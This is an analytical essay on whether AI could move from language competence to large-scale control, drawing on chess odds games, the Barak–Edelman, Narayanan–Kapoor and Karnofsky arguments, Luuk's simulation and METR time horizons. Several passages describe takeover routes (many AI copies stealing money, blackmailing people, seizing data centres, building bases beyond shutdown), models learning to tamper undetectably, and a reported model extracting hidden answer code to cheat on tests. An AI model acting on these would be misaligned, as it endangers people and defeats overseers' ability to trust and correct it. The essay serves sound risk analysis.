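He got a usable answer by comparing two versions of Stockfish, one from 2013 and one from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the new one, but a good home computer had become only about eight times faster at running the engine in those years. The faster hardware closed 189 points of the rating gap, which is half of it on one rating list and 30% on another. He concluded that hardware explains 30% to 50% of the progress and software the rest. The games were all very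 short, and he assumed rather than showed that longer ones would give a similar result.

The shares also depend on the target level of play. In another comparison, hippke used Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. A team could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing if it had had modern software, or for less than a thousandth of the cost if it had had modern hardware. By that measure hardware mattered more. But software matters more for matching the engines of 2015, because old programs gain so little from extra computing that no realistic amount would bring them to that level.

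The contributions of hardware and software also aren't fully separate, because some of the software improvements exist only because of better hardware. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change by having the program play thousands of games on volunteers' computers, which they couldn't have done in 1994.

The most interesting result for the small-step claim is that a home computer could have beaten Kasparov in 1994 if anyone had known how to program it. If AI today also lacks only the right ideas, a discovery could advance it a long way very quickly, as Byrnes expects of brain-like algorithms. If AI needs much more computing power as well, the step will take longer. We can't tell from chess which of these is true of AI, because chess algorithms and hardware both improved gradually.

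### How chess differs from the world

Several features of chess make it unusually easy for a machine to learn. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and a program can calculate exactly which position will follow any sequence of moves. Every game ends with a clear result, and a program can play a huge number of practice games. AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself. An AI could not practise taking over a country that many times, and a simulation would only help if its designers already knew how people and governments would respond.

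Other differences could make the world easier than chess for a clever machine. Chess players take turns, so a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still gets only one move for each of its opponent's. Outside chess, it might act many times before anybody reacted. Against human opponents, it could also try to hide resources, invent new tools, or persuade people on the other side to defect, none of which is possible in chess.

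Chess players also start with equal forces, but in a conflict between an AI and humanity, people would begin with nearly all the weapons, factories and money. A chess engine's strength from an equal start is therefore weak evidence about such a conflict. However, chess has a traditional handicap called giving odds, in which the stronger player starts without some of their pieces.

### Skill against material

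In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal used handicap games to test a common argument about AI. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared people fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster. The amateur can't say how they will lose, but can be sure that they will. Titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of 1,100, played Stockfish 14, which he put at 3,549. The Elo formula gives him about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning from an equal start.

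titotal lost only one game in ten when Stockfish played without its queen. He avoided large blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, he began with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, an advantage of 30%. Once both sides had exchanged their bishops and knights, he led 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish had too few pieces left to set traps. Stockfish won about half the games when it played without two bishops. When it played without a rook, it won nearly all of them, and titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. A rook does little until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the missing material.

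He concluded that there will always be some imbalance of resources that intelligence can't overcome. If people caught a rogue AI early, they might have such an advantage, and a less intelligent AI that they controlled might help them defeat a more intelligent one. He also admitted that the experiment provides very little evidence about how large the advantage would have to be, and that secrecy, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side.

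Some readers objected that a clever AI would avoid a fight until it was sure to win, so people might never get to use their extra queen. Others said Stockfish was the wrong opponent because it assumes the other side will reply perfectly. When it is a queen down, every line of play looks lost, so it picks moves that delay defeat instead of moves that might confuse an amateur. Commenters predicted that an engine trained to play with missing pieces would do much better.

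They were right. Leela Chess Zero is a free engine that, like AlphaZero, learned by playing itself. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), published by the project, reports that the engine's ordinary networks also played badly with pieces missing. Without the bishops, the engine played as though they were still on the board. A network trained on odds games largely solved this. By then Leela performed at a rating of 2,000 to 2,700 without its queen, depending on how much time the players had.

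Titotal's online ratings were 1,200 in very fast games and 1,600 in slower ones. If the figure of 2,000 is on a similar scale, the formula gives even a player rated 1,600 an expected score of only 9% against Leela without its queen. Titotal scored about 90% against Stockfish with the same handicap. Most of this difference comes from training Leela for the situation it would face and the mistakes people make in it, rather than from Leela being better at ordinary chess.

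| Leela's handicap | Speed | Opponents | Leela's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move | Club players and masters, average rating 2,166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes each, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2,714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A queen, in exchange for a knight | 3 minutes each, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, an elite grandmaster | 14 points to 20 |

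The first two rows come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). At the tournament, held that November, people played on real boards for prize money under supervision, so cheating is unlikely to explain the results. Leela scored 22 points out of 31 (71%) at rook odds. By the Elo formula, that is a performance 155 points above the average opponent's rating, or about 2,321. Leela ran on one home computer and played up to 12 games at once. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy score of at least 97%, measured by comparing their moves with Stockfish's.

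In fast games at the same odds, Leela's performance rating was about 2,909, nearly 600 points higher. People make more mistakes when they have to hurry, and Leela is good at producing complicated positions where mistakes are likely. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, lost to it by 9½ to 4½ at rook odds and by 14 to 2 at knight odds, as Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He drew the match at full queen odds, with only about a minute each.

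Kaufman, who once played Mac Hack without his queen, now helps run the Leela programs. In 2026 he offered $300 to the first titled player to win a series of fast games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters failed and only Xiong succeeded, after losing more games than he won on his first day. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second a move helped the human player a lot, and Kaufman expected Leela's results to get worse with every minute added to the clock.

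Results from online play need some caution. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which groups games by the human player's rating, warns that its figures are probably biased in Leela's favour. Leela's colour also makes a large difference. For fast games at queen odds, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) gives a break-even online rating of 2,767 when Leela plays White and 2,607 when it plays Black.

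Titotal is still right that a large enough material advantage outweighs skill. Leela can't win with only a king, and Xiong did beat it. But titotal greatly underestimated how much material it takes to beat an engine that has prepared for such games. The value of extra material also depends on the weaker player. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near International Master level but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. Humanity's weapons and factories would likewise be worth less if people were slow to notice the danger or couldn't agree on how to use them.

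Chess firmly supports premise 3, because programs passed the best human players and kept improving, to the point that they could win even after giving up a rook. It gives much weaker support to the 2010 comment's forecast that control will follow understanding in less time than chess programs took. That interval was 40, 30 or nine years in chess, depending on the starting point, and a few months for the last stage in Go. Machines can practise both games at almost no expense. Nobody knows how much practice an AI would need to control large-scale outcomes, or which human advantage would be equivalent to starting a chess game a queen ahead.

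## Whether more intelligence is enough to gain control

The 2010 commenter paired Einstein with George W. Bush to show how little human minds differ. Bush was supposedly the less intelligent of the two, but he controlled far more of the world than Einstein did. This is a problem for premise 4, the claim that intelligence modestly above the human level is enough for large-scale control.

### Bush and Einstein

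George W. Bush's control came from being president. He was a former president's son and the governor of Texas, he had the support of his party and its donors, and he won Florida, which decided the 2000 election, by 537 votes. From his first day as president, millions of soldiers and officials worked under him. Einstein's largest effect on world politics depended on another president, Franklin Roosevelt. In 1939 Einstein signed a letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard had mostly drafted, warning Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The United States eventually built one, but the army considered Einstein a security risk and kept him out of the project.

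Office, allies and luck can therefore outweigh a difference in intelligence as large as the one between these two men. This doesn't show that intelligence matters little, because both men are within the human range. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players score most, but a team of ten-year-olds would lose every game against them. If human minds differ little (premise 2), access to armies and money will explain most differences in power between people, but no amount of either could make up for a gap in intelligence as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees.

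That defence depends on premise 2. Someone who accepts that the range of human intelligence is wide, and that Einstein was far more intelligent than Bush, has to explain why such a large advantage brought Einstein so little control. Part of the explanation may be that he didn't want control. In 1952 he declined the Israeli government's offer of the country's presidency, a mostly ceremonial post.

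In the 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, computer scientists Barak and Edelman cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and those who became mayors about 0.6. Doctors had scored higher, at 1.2, though the chief executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

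A reader of the essay thought this was its weakest point. Chief executives score well above average, boards choose them imperfectly, and experience matters too, so ability could still make a large difference to their performance. The pattern across company sizes also suggests that intelligence matters. The heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees averaged only 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, less than half as far above it as the heads of the largest companies.

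*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay from 2026, gives a different reply: powerful people obtain intelligence the only way they can, by hiring physicists. It concludes that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power, because a person also needs courage and goals, and that a computer needs no courage and will get its goals from people. But hiring physicists shows that power can buy intelligence, while Premise 4 also requires that intelligence can be used to gain power.

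### From brainpower to power

Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the pairs in the Winograd test, reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) and questioned whether greater intelligence brings greater power. Bostrom had argued that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in our ancestors' evolution had brought no such gain. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be to us as a man is to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant to a mouse, since an elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but does not rule mice.

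A threshold that brains had to cross could explain both observations. Barak and Edelman compare it to one in computing, where very simple machines differ in what they can compute, but beyond a certain point every machine can compute whatever the others can, given enough time and memory. They suspect that humans crossed a similar threshold when, as Henrich also argues, they became able to build on one another's knowledge, and that individual intelligence has not limited humanity since. An AI would need to cross a second threshold, above ours, to be to us as we are to other animals. Nobody knows whether a second threshold exists, and the one known crossing is not enough evidence to determine that.

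A few months after the review, MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that an AI needn't be all-powerful to have a decisive advantage, since humans have one over chimpanzees despite the many limits on human power. The reply also objected to the elephant example, because the advantages that Bostrom lists for machines are far larger than the differences between mammals. For example, transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. Scientists who thought a million times faster than ours, but were otherwise the same, could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour.

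Davis had said that running faster only saves time, because a slow machine can do anything a fast one can if people wait long enough. In a conflict, though, opponents won't wait for the slower side to catch up. MIRI gives the example of a person who travels a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want, and who might come to dominate that world. The example makes domination look too easy, because the traveller brings technology as well as knowledge. A traveller with knowledge alone would have to persuade a blacksmith to make the parts, and perhaps persuade the local rulers to let them live.

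MIRI also noted that if "intelligence" just means a kind of power, the claim that more intelligence brings more power is trivial. A defender can make premise 4 true in this way, by calling a system superintelligent only if it can get its way in the world. But premise 3 then becomes harder to defend, because it requires machines to keep improving at whatever brings control, not just to become better than people at mathematics or programming.

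### Long plans in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that a single AI will one day far outperform everyone alive today in many fields. They doubt that it would have much of an advantage in long-term strategy, because extra skill stops improving predictions beyond some point in the future.

If the error in a forecast doubles every day, halving the error in the starting data extends the useful forecast by one day, and making the data a thousand times more accurate extends it by only ten. Weather forecasting works roughly like this. Large computer models are much better than simple rules over a few days, but their advantage disappears in longer forecasts. Barak and Edelman think that companies and countries are similar, since their futures depend on many people who are hard to predict.

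Barak and Edelman imagine two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser recommends steps and explains each one, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive follows a strategy too complicated to explain, like a chess engine that gives up its queen based on thousands of possible continuations. The board would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see almost no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they argue that the real world is too noisy for a plan that depends on long chains of moves and countermoves.

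They also think that it will be hard to train long-term planners. If 1% of a system's actions lead to a dead end, it will get through 100 actions 37% of the time, but through 1,000 only about once in 23,000 attempts. If the reward comes only at the end, the system then has almost nothing to learn from. Chess programs avoid this problem because they can play millions of games and return to any position.

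Later developments have weakened this part of the essay most. When Barak and Edelman wrote it, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, but developers have since used it to train models for much longer tasks. Dead ends in real tasks are also often reversible. A programmer can undo a change that breaks something, and a model that learns to do the same can recover from many mistakes.

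The argument about prediction is stronger, but it applies best to plans that an agent fixes in advance. A sailor crossing an ocean can't predict the wind for the whole voyage, but she can adjust the sails as it changes. An AI that wanted control could adjust its plans in the same way. Money, computers and allies are useful in almost any future, so it could collect them by succeeding at one short task after another, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strongest at short tasks.

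One reader of the essay pointed out that an AI has to find only one long plan that works, so a takeover can't be ruled out just because long plans tend to fail. Another disputed the division of jobs behind the Swedish comparison, arguing that scientists often follow long programmes while many executives look no further than the next quarter. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a route to proving the Poincaré conjecture that Grigori Perelman later completed.

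### People with AI tools of their own

An AI gaining power through a series of short tasks would face people who were also using AI for short tasks. Barak and Edelman therefore think the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and a humanity equipped with every AI that has only short-term ones. They picture two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers. To win control, the AI would need a large strategic advantage over humans who had equally good engineers, programmers and security staff. They suggest, for example, that AI could help people write software that can be mathematically proven secure, which would also protect it from human criminals.

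In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for examining power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People have become powerful mainly by using tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by definition, since every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people with AI. It uses chess as a cautionary example. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program play as a team, and for years such teams beat programs playing alone. By about 2013, according to the essay, the human had become useless. Barak and Edelman mention the same history in a footnote and suppose that the tournaments ended because the humans had nothing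 left to contribute.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that chess rewards speed, which people lack. They think many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", which nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random, and that people already perform close to that limit. They therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform people with AI tools at forecasting events or at persuasion. If they are right, an AI could improve only so far at two of the skills a politician most needs.

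*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that people can't easily tell a limit in the world from a limit in themselves. Accuracy in predicting protein shapes had stuck at around 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The earlier predictions also came from computer programs, so this was a limit of human ingenuity rather than of unaided human thought. AlphaFold shows that an apparent ceiling can be false, but it doesn't show that the apparent ceiling on political forecasting is false, because a protein folds in much the same way every time and an election happens only once. Persuasion is easier to test, and the experiments in the next section go against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

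Their argument about institutions doesn't depend on any such ceiling. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, describes a long causal chain between a more capable AI and an effect on society. An AI does good or harm only when somebody deploys it, so companies, governments and other institutions have many opportunities to limit it. For example, a bank can prevent even a brilliant model from moving its money by denying the model access to its accounts.

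This is a good description of AI that acts only with permission. An AI that broke into the bank would skip several of these steps, so the argument holds only if institutions can also keep such an AI out. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the systems themselves, which is partly a recommendation. Companies may still give AI broad access because that makes it more useful.

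In *AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the idea of an AI seeking power. They build on earlier work arguing that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. This is an objection to the claim that an AI would try to take control. Premise 4 is only that an AI could succeed if it tried, and a person with a goal could supply the motive.

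People with AI tools also need to be able to trust them. One of Barak and Edelman's readers argued that if AI becomes much better than people at short tasks, people will depend on AI to monitor other AI, and the monitors may have the same faults they are meant to detect. Developers could make this problem worse by accident. If they punish a model each time they find that it has tampered with its results, it may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways they won't later discover, which requires it to think further ahead than they intended.

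### Waiting for experiments

Another objection is that gaining control may require a new weapon or manufacturing method, and finding one that works can take experiments as well as reasoning. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012, after building the Large Hadron Collider. If a drug causes harm only after five years, even a cleverer chemist can't discover that in a one-week trial. MIRI conceded that if a breakthrough needs a giant particle accelerator, building it may delay an AI more than its thinking speed does.

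Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, built a simulation to estimate how much intelligence helps under this constraint. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) describes an imaginary science with 100 hypotheses, some of which a simulated researcher can test only after confirming others. Most versions also include many ideas that lead nowhere. The simulated researcher tests one idea at a time, and every test takes the same time regardless of the researcher's intelligence.

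Intelligence in this model is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the researcher picks the best available idea, and otherwise picks at random. If r is the share of ideas that would lead to progress, then

chance of picking a useful idea = β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk gives an ordinary researcher a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one 0.9. If half of all ideas are useful, their chances are 0.55 and 0.95, so the superintelligent researcher's chance is only 1.7 times as high. If hardly any ideas are useful, the ratio approaches its upper limit of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9.

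He ran each version 100 times and measured how long the researchers took to make all the progress they could. In two versions he added ten "chokepoints", discoveries that need authorisation first. These take 20 times as long as an ordinary test in the digital version and five times as long in the physical one.

| Version | Useless ideas added per real hypothesis | Time per test | Ordinary researcher's total time | Superintelligent researcher's total time | Speed-up |
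|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available | 0 | 1 | 22 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| The same, with more false leads | 3 | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 9 | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with chokepoints | 9 | 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 9 | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with chokepoints | 9 | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the physical version, superintelligence gives almost the largest speed-up the model allows, yet the work still takes over 90 times as long as in the digital version. Luuk concludes that superintelligence has little to speed up where ideas are easy to find, and that where they are hard to find it helps a lot, but each test in physical research is slow. Chokepoints also slow the superintelligent researcher proportionally more, because it wastes so little time elsewhere. In the digital version, they make the superintelligent researcher almost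 five times slower and the ordinary researcher only 1.6 times slower, though the superintelligent one still finishes well ahead.

The ceiling of nine follows from the assumptions alone. Since β can't exceed 1, nobody can be more than ten times as good as the ordinary researcher. Luuk also tried a much weaker baseline, with a β of 0.0009, which raised the ceiling to 1,000, and superintelligence was then up to 82 times as fast. Nobody has measured β for real scientists, so we can't tell from the model which figure to use.

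The model is even more restrictive in how it treats thought. It assumes that thinking takes no time, so a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours has no advantage. Both researchers make about the same discoveries, so a superintelligence never finds anything that an ordinary researcher would have missed. It also can't design a test that settles ten questions at once or build an instrument that speeds up later tests. Luuk acknowledges that the fixed time per test is the model's strongest assumption and that better instruments could shorten later tests, but he argues that developing them takes slow tests too.

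He grants an exception for digital domains, where someone looking for a flaw in a program, a way into a network or a way to manipulate a financial system can run tests at computer speed. A superintelligent AI could therefore progress very quickly there unless something independent of the software, such as a physical key or a second person's approval, blocked it. The exception is large because so many banks, factories and governments run on networked computers. So the experimental bottleneck, though a good reason to doubt that an AI could invent new physical technology in a weekend, is a much weaker reason to doubt that it could quickly take over existing technology.

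### How much a fast mind could infer

The argument that more intelligence is enough starts from the idea that a much better mind might need far fewer experiments. In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humans are the fast thinkers, with an average IQ of 140. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern aimed at the Earth. After about a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits of data. Statisticians and physicists notice that the pattern repeats at regular intervals, treat it as a picture and spend ten years analysing it. When a second picture arrives, it fits one of their two leading theories, that they are seeing objects in a five-dimensional space. By the third picture, they have worked out most of the physics of another universe.

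Thousands of years later, the humans realise that the senders are rather stupid aliens who are trying to teach them the word for "rock". The humans pretend to be stupid too, talk the aliens into giving them internet access, and read the aliens' physics papers, learning more from the experiments than the aliens had. Then they send instructions to laboratories that make the aliens' equivalent of proteins, and trick somebody into mixing the vials. The proteins assemble into tiny machines, which build better machines. All this happens within half a billion human years of the first conversation, which is only three days for the aliens.

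Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein was far from using the available evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, as one hypothesis among others, by the third frame. The theoretical limit is high, since each bit of data can be expected to rule out up to half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. He complains that people who say inference has limits tend to assume those limits are close to what humans can do.

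But as he also says, a bit of data helps only if its value depends on what you're trying to learn. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam can record. A superintelligence might think of both theories, but it couldn't work out from three frames which was right. Physicists could choose between them because they had other observations, such as the orbit of Mercury.

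The humans in the story also need more than inference to take over. They use the aliens' published experiments, the aliens' laboratories and a gullible helper, and their designs have to work with very little physical testing. Published experiments and laboratories exist today too, so the story is most relevant to the experimental objection if people have already done most of the necessary experiments without noticing everything the results imply. That must be true more often in some fields than in others, and an AI would still have to make its designs to find out which ones failed.

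### A list of strategic skills

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to specify which skills would let an AI gain control. He names six "cognitive superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI wouldn't need all six at first, because one that was good enough at improving itself could then acquire the rest.

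Barak and Edelman reply that hacking, research and productivity are the skills of engineers and scientists, who don't usually run countries. They doubt that social manipulation goes far, because being more intelligent than a dog or a child doesn't help much in getting a bone from the dog or a toy from the child. Their argument about prediction also applies to strategizing. As for self-improvement, if AI becomes more capable mainly through more computing power, rewriting its own code will soon stop helping, and it will have to acquire more computers before it can become more intelligent.

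Their reply about engineers is convincing for human engineers, who work for pay and mostly obey the law. Hackers don't run their countries, partly because they don't try and partly because the police would arrest them if they did. An AI that could break into most computers, and that nobody could arrest, would be in a different position. The comparison with dogs is also less reassuring than it sounds, because people who may fail to persuade a dog to give up a bone can offer it a sausage instead, and over thousands of years people have bred dogs to suit themselves.

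### Human-level ability in millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs about as capable as people could gain control by being numerous, without any of these superpowers. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves.

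The number of copies is very uncertain. Barak and Edelman, for another purpose, estimate that a worker reads or hears about two million tokens (pieces of words) a year, and that developers would train an AI on about a trillion. That is half a million years of a worker's reading, though the essay says five million, apparently by mistake. Since training takes roughly three times as much computing per token as running, the same computers could run about 1.5 million such workers for a year. Karnofsky's figure is much higher because it assumes a far larger training run. A model that reasons at length also uses many more tokens than a worker reads, which lowers the number of copies. Even 1.5 million workers, none of whom need sleep, would be about as many as Amazon employs.

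Karnofsky thinks such a population could defeat humanity if its members worked together to do so. They could earn or steal money, buy more computers, and recruit people through payment, deception or blackmail. Eventually they could set up a base that people couldn't easily attack or switch off, and keep growing.

This route does not depend on premises 2 and 3. If premise 3 is false and machines stop improving once they match a competent professional, their owners can still run millions of copies. If premise 2 is also false and AI takes fifty years to get from the level of the village idiot to that of the professional, the copies will arrive later, but the step from the first professional-level AI to a population of them will be just as short. Premise 4 becomes the claim that ordinary human intelligence, rather than intelligence above the human level, is enough if there are enough copies with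 a common purpose.

In that case, the reversal of Bush and Einstein supports the argument, because if organisation matters more than brilliance, we should worry about a large organisation of ordinary minds. Barak and Edelman's doubts about superhuman strategy also matter much less, because the copies need to plan only as well as human generals and executives do.

This route also has weak points. The copies start out on computers that belong to people, who can turn them off if they notice in time. Davis suggested fitting every dangerous machine with a hidden device that cuts its power, or even sets off a small grenade, when signaled. That is easier with a robot in a laboratory than with software that has copied itself to rented servers in ten countries. The copies also have to share a goal and coordinate without being detected, which might be hard if they worked for thousands of different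 owners.

Karnofsky's argument starts from human-level AI, not from language competence. People have run huge numbers of copies of GPT-4 at once, but the copies didn't amount to an army because each lacked too many of a competent employee's abilities. His argument shortens the last part of the step, from one human-level AI to control, but leaves open how long it takes to get from conversation to human-level work.

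### What the two sides would need to find out

Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as how much an advantage in planning pays off over long periods. Investors could test this with a real version of Barak and Edelman's two firms, giving equal sums to companies run by AI and to companies run by people with AI staff. The experiment would take years and need many companies, because one lucky product can hide bad management. If the AI-run firms did no better after five years, premise 4 would look weaker, though Karnofsky's version of it would be unaffected. If they pulled further ahead each year, Barak and Edelman's main argument would be wrong.

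Another question is how fast an AI could gain resources. An AI that started with a million dollars and doubled it every month would have about four billion after a year. If it doubled its money once a year, it would have two million. The faster rate might be possible through theft or trading, until somebody noticed or the opportunity ran out, but it is hard to imagine for anything that requires building factories or power stations. An AI that could take over existing data centres would avoid most of that delay, which makes computer security unusually important.

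The sides also differ on whether defenders would have comparable AI. People would begin any conflict with most of the weapons and money, and they might have AI nearly as good as their opponent's, but it would help only if institutions were using it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, over decades in areas where mistakes are dangerous. That would keep AI away from the controls of power stations and hospitals for a long time, but it would also delay the AI tools that Barak and Edelman expect to be used for defense, while an attacker could act without waiting for institutional approval.

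## What AI systems have managed since they learned to handle language

Machines became competent with language by 2023. If controlling large-scale outcomes were only slightly harder, they should since have moved quickly from completing tasks to running businesses and beyond. Their record since 2023 is only a partial test of whether the step is small, because nobody has asked a model to direct a state, and nearly all the evidence comes from tasks, small shops and conversations with one person at a time.

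Failures at running a shop are better evidence about AI's abilities than the absence of AI-run governments. An owner would have a good reason to hand a shop over to a model that could run it better than the manager, but no country would hand over its army just because a model could command it well. A model might therefore be able to direct a state long before anyone let it try.

### How METR measures a time horizon

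The longest record is METR's series of time horizons, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group produces it. METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. It then runs each model on every task six times and checks suspicious runs for cheating.

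Finally METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of a task for a person and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where a larger k means that success falls more sharply as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The curve has the same shape as the one for Elo ratings, with a longer task in place of a stronger opponent.

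A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and a model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. People often misread the horizon as meaning that the model works unattended for two hours, or that it can do half of everything that takes a person two hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

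METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault. This makes the measure more relevant to controlling large-scale outcomes than a set of exam questions would be, because a long campaign also consists of steps that depend on how earlier ones went.

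### From three minutes to sixteen hours

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
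| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, the horizon doubled about eight times in three years. All the figures except the last come from a revision that METR (2026) published in January. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

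When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The best models fail too few of those tasks for METR to locate their limit. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of these 31 tasks and estimated the rest. In a March note, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

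These errors affect any single figure more than they affect the trend. Halving every recent horizon would set the trend back by one doubling, or about four months.

Cheating is becoming a more serious problem. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained details of the expected answer. Its estimated horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated. Finding a shortcut that the examiners missed takes some ability, but not the ability the horizon is supposed to measure.

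### Shorter horizons at higher reliability

Models can reliably do only much shorter tasks. On METR's older set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours.

If Mythos Preview's horizons are 16 hours and four hours, k in the formula is 1, and extending the curve gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. This is only a rough calculation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. But the figure suggests that the tasks the model can do reliably are much shorter than those it has an even chance of completing. A programmer can try again after a failure, but an AI trying to take over a country might give itself away the first time something went wrong.

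The 80% horizon has still risen fast enough to surprise people. In August 2025 a commenter replied to tdo that GPT-5's horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress whose steepest curve reached four hours at the end of 2025. The commenter couldn't see how any model would manage eight times GPT-5's horizon by then. Mythos Preview exceeded that a few months after that date, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

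### Work that is harder to mark

METR's tasks are mostly computer work with a clear right answer. In a January note, METR (2026) applied its method to other fields and found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen. Models perceive images too poorly to do those tasks well. The same note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

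A factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings. METR found exponential growth in the other fields too, so the lagging fields might be only about two years behind if they improve at the same pace. The gap could take much longer to close where no program can grade the work. METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it against certain tests.

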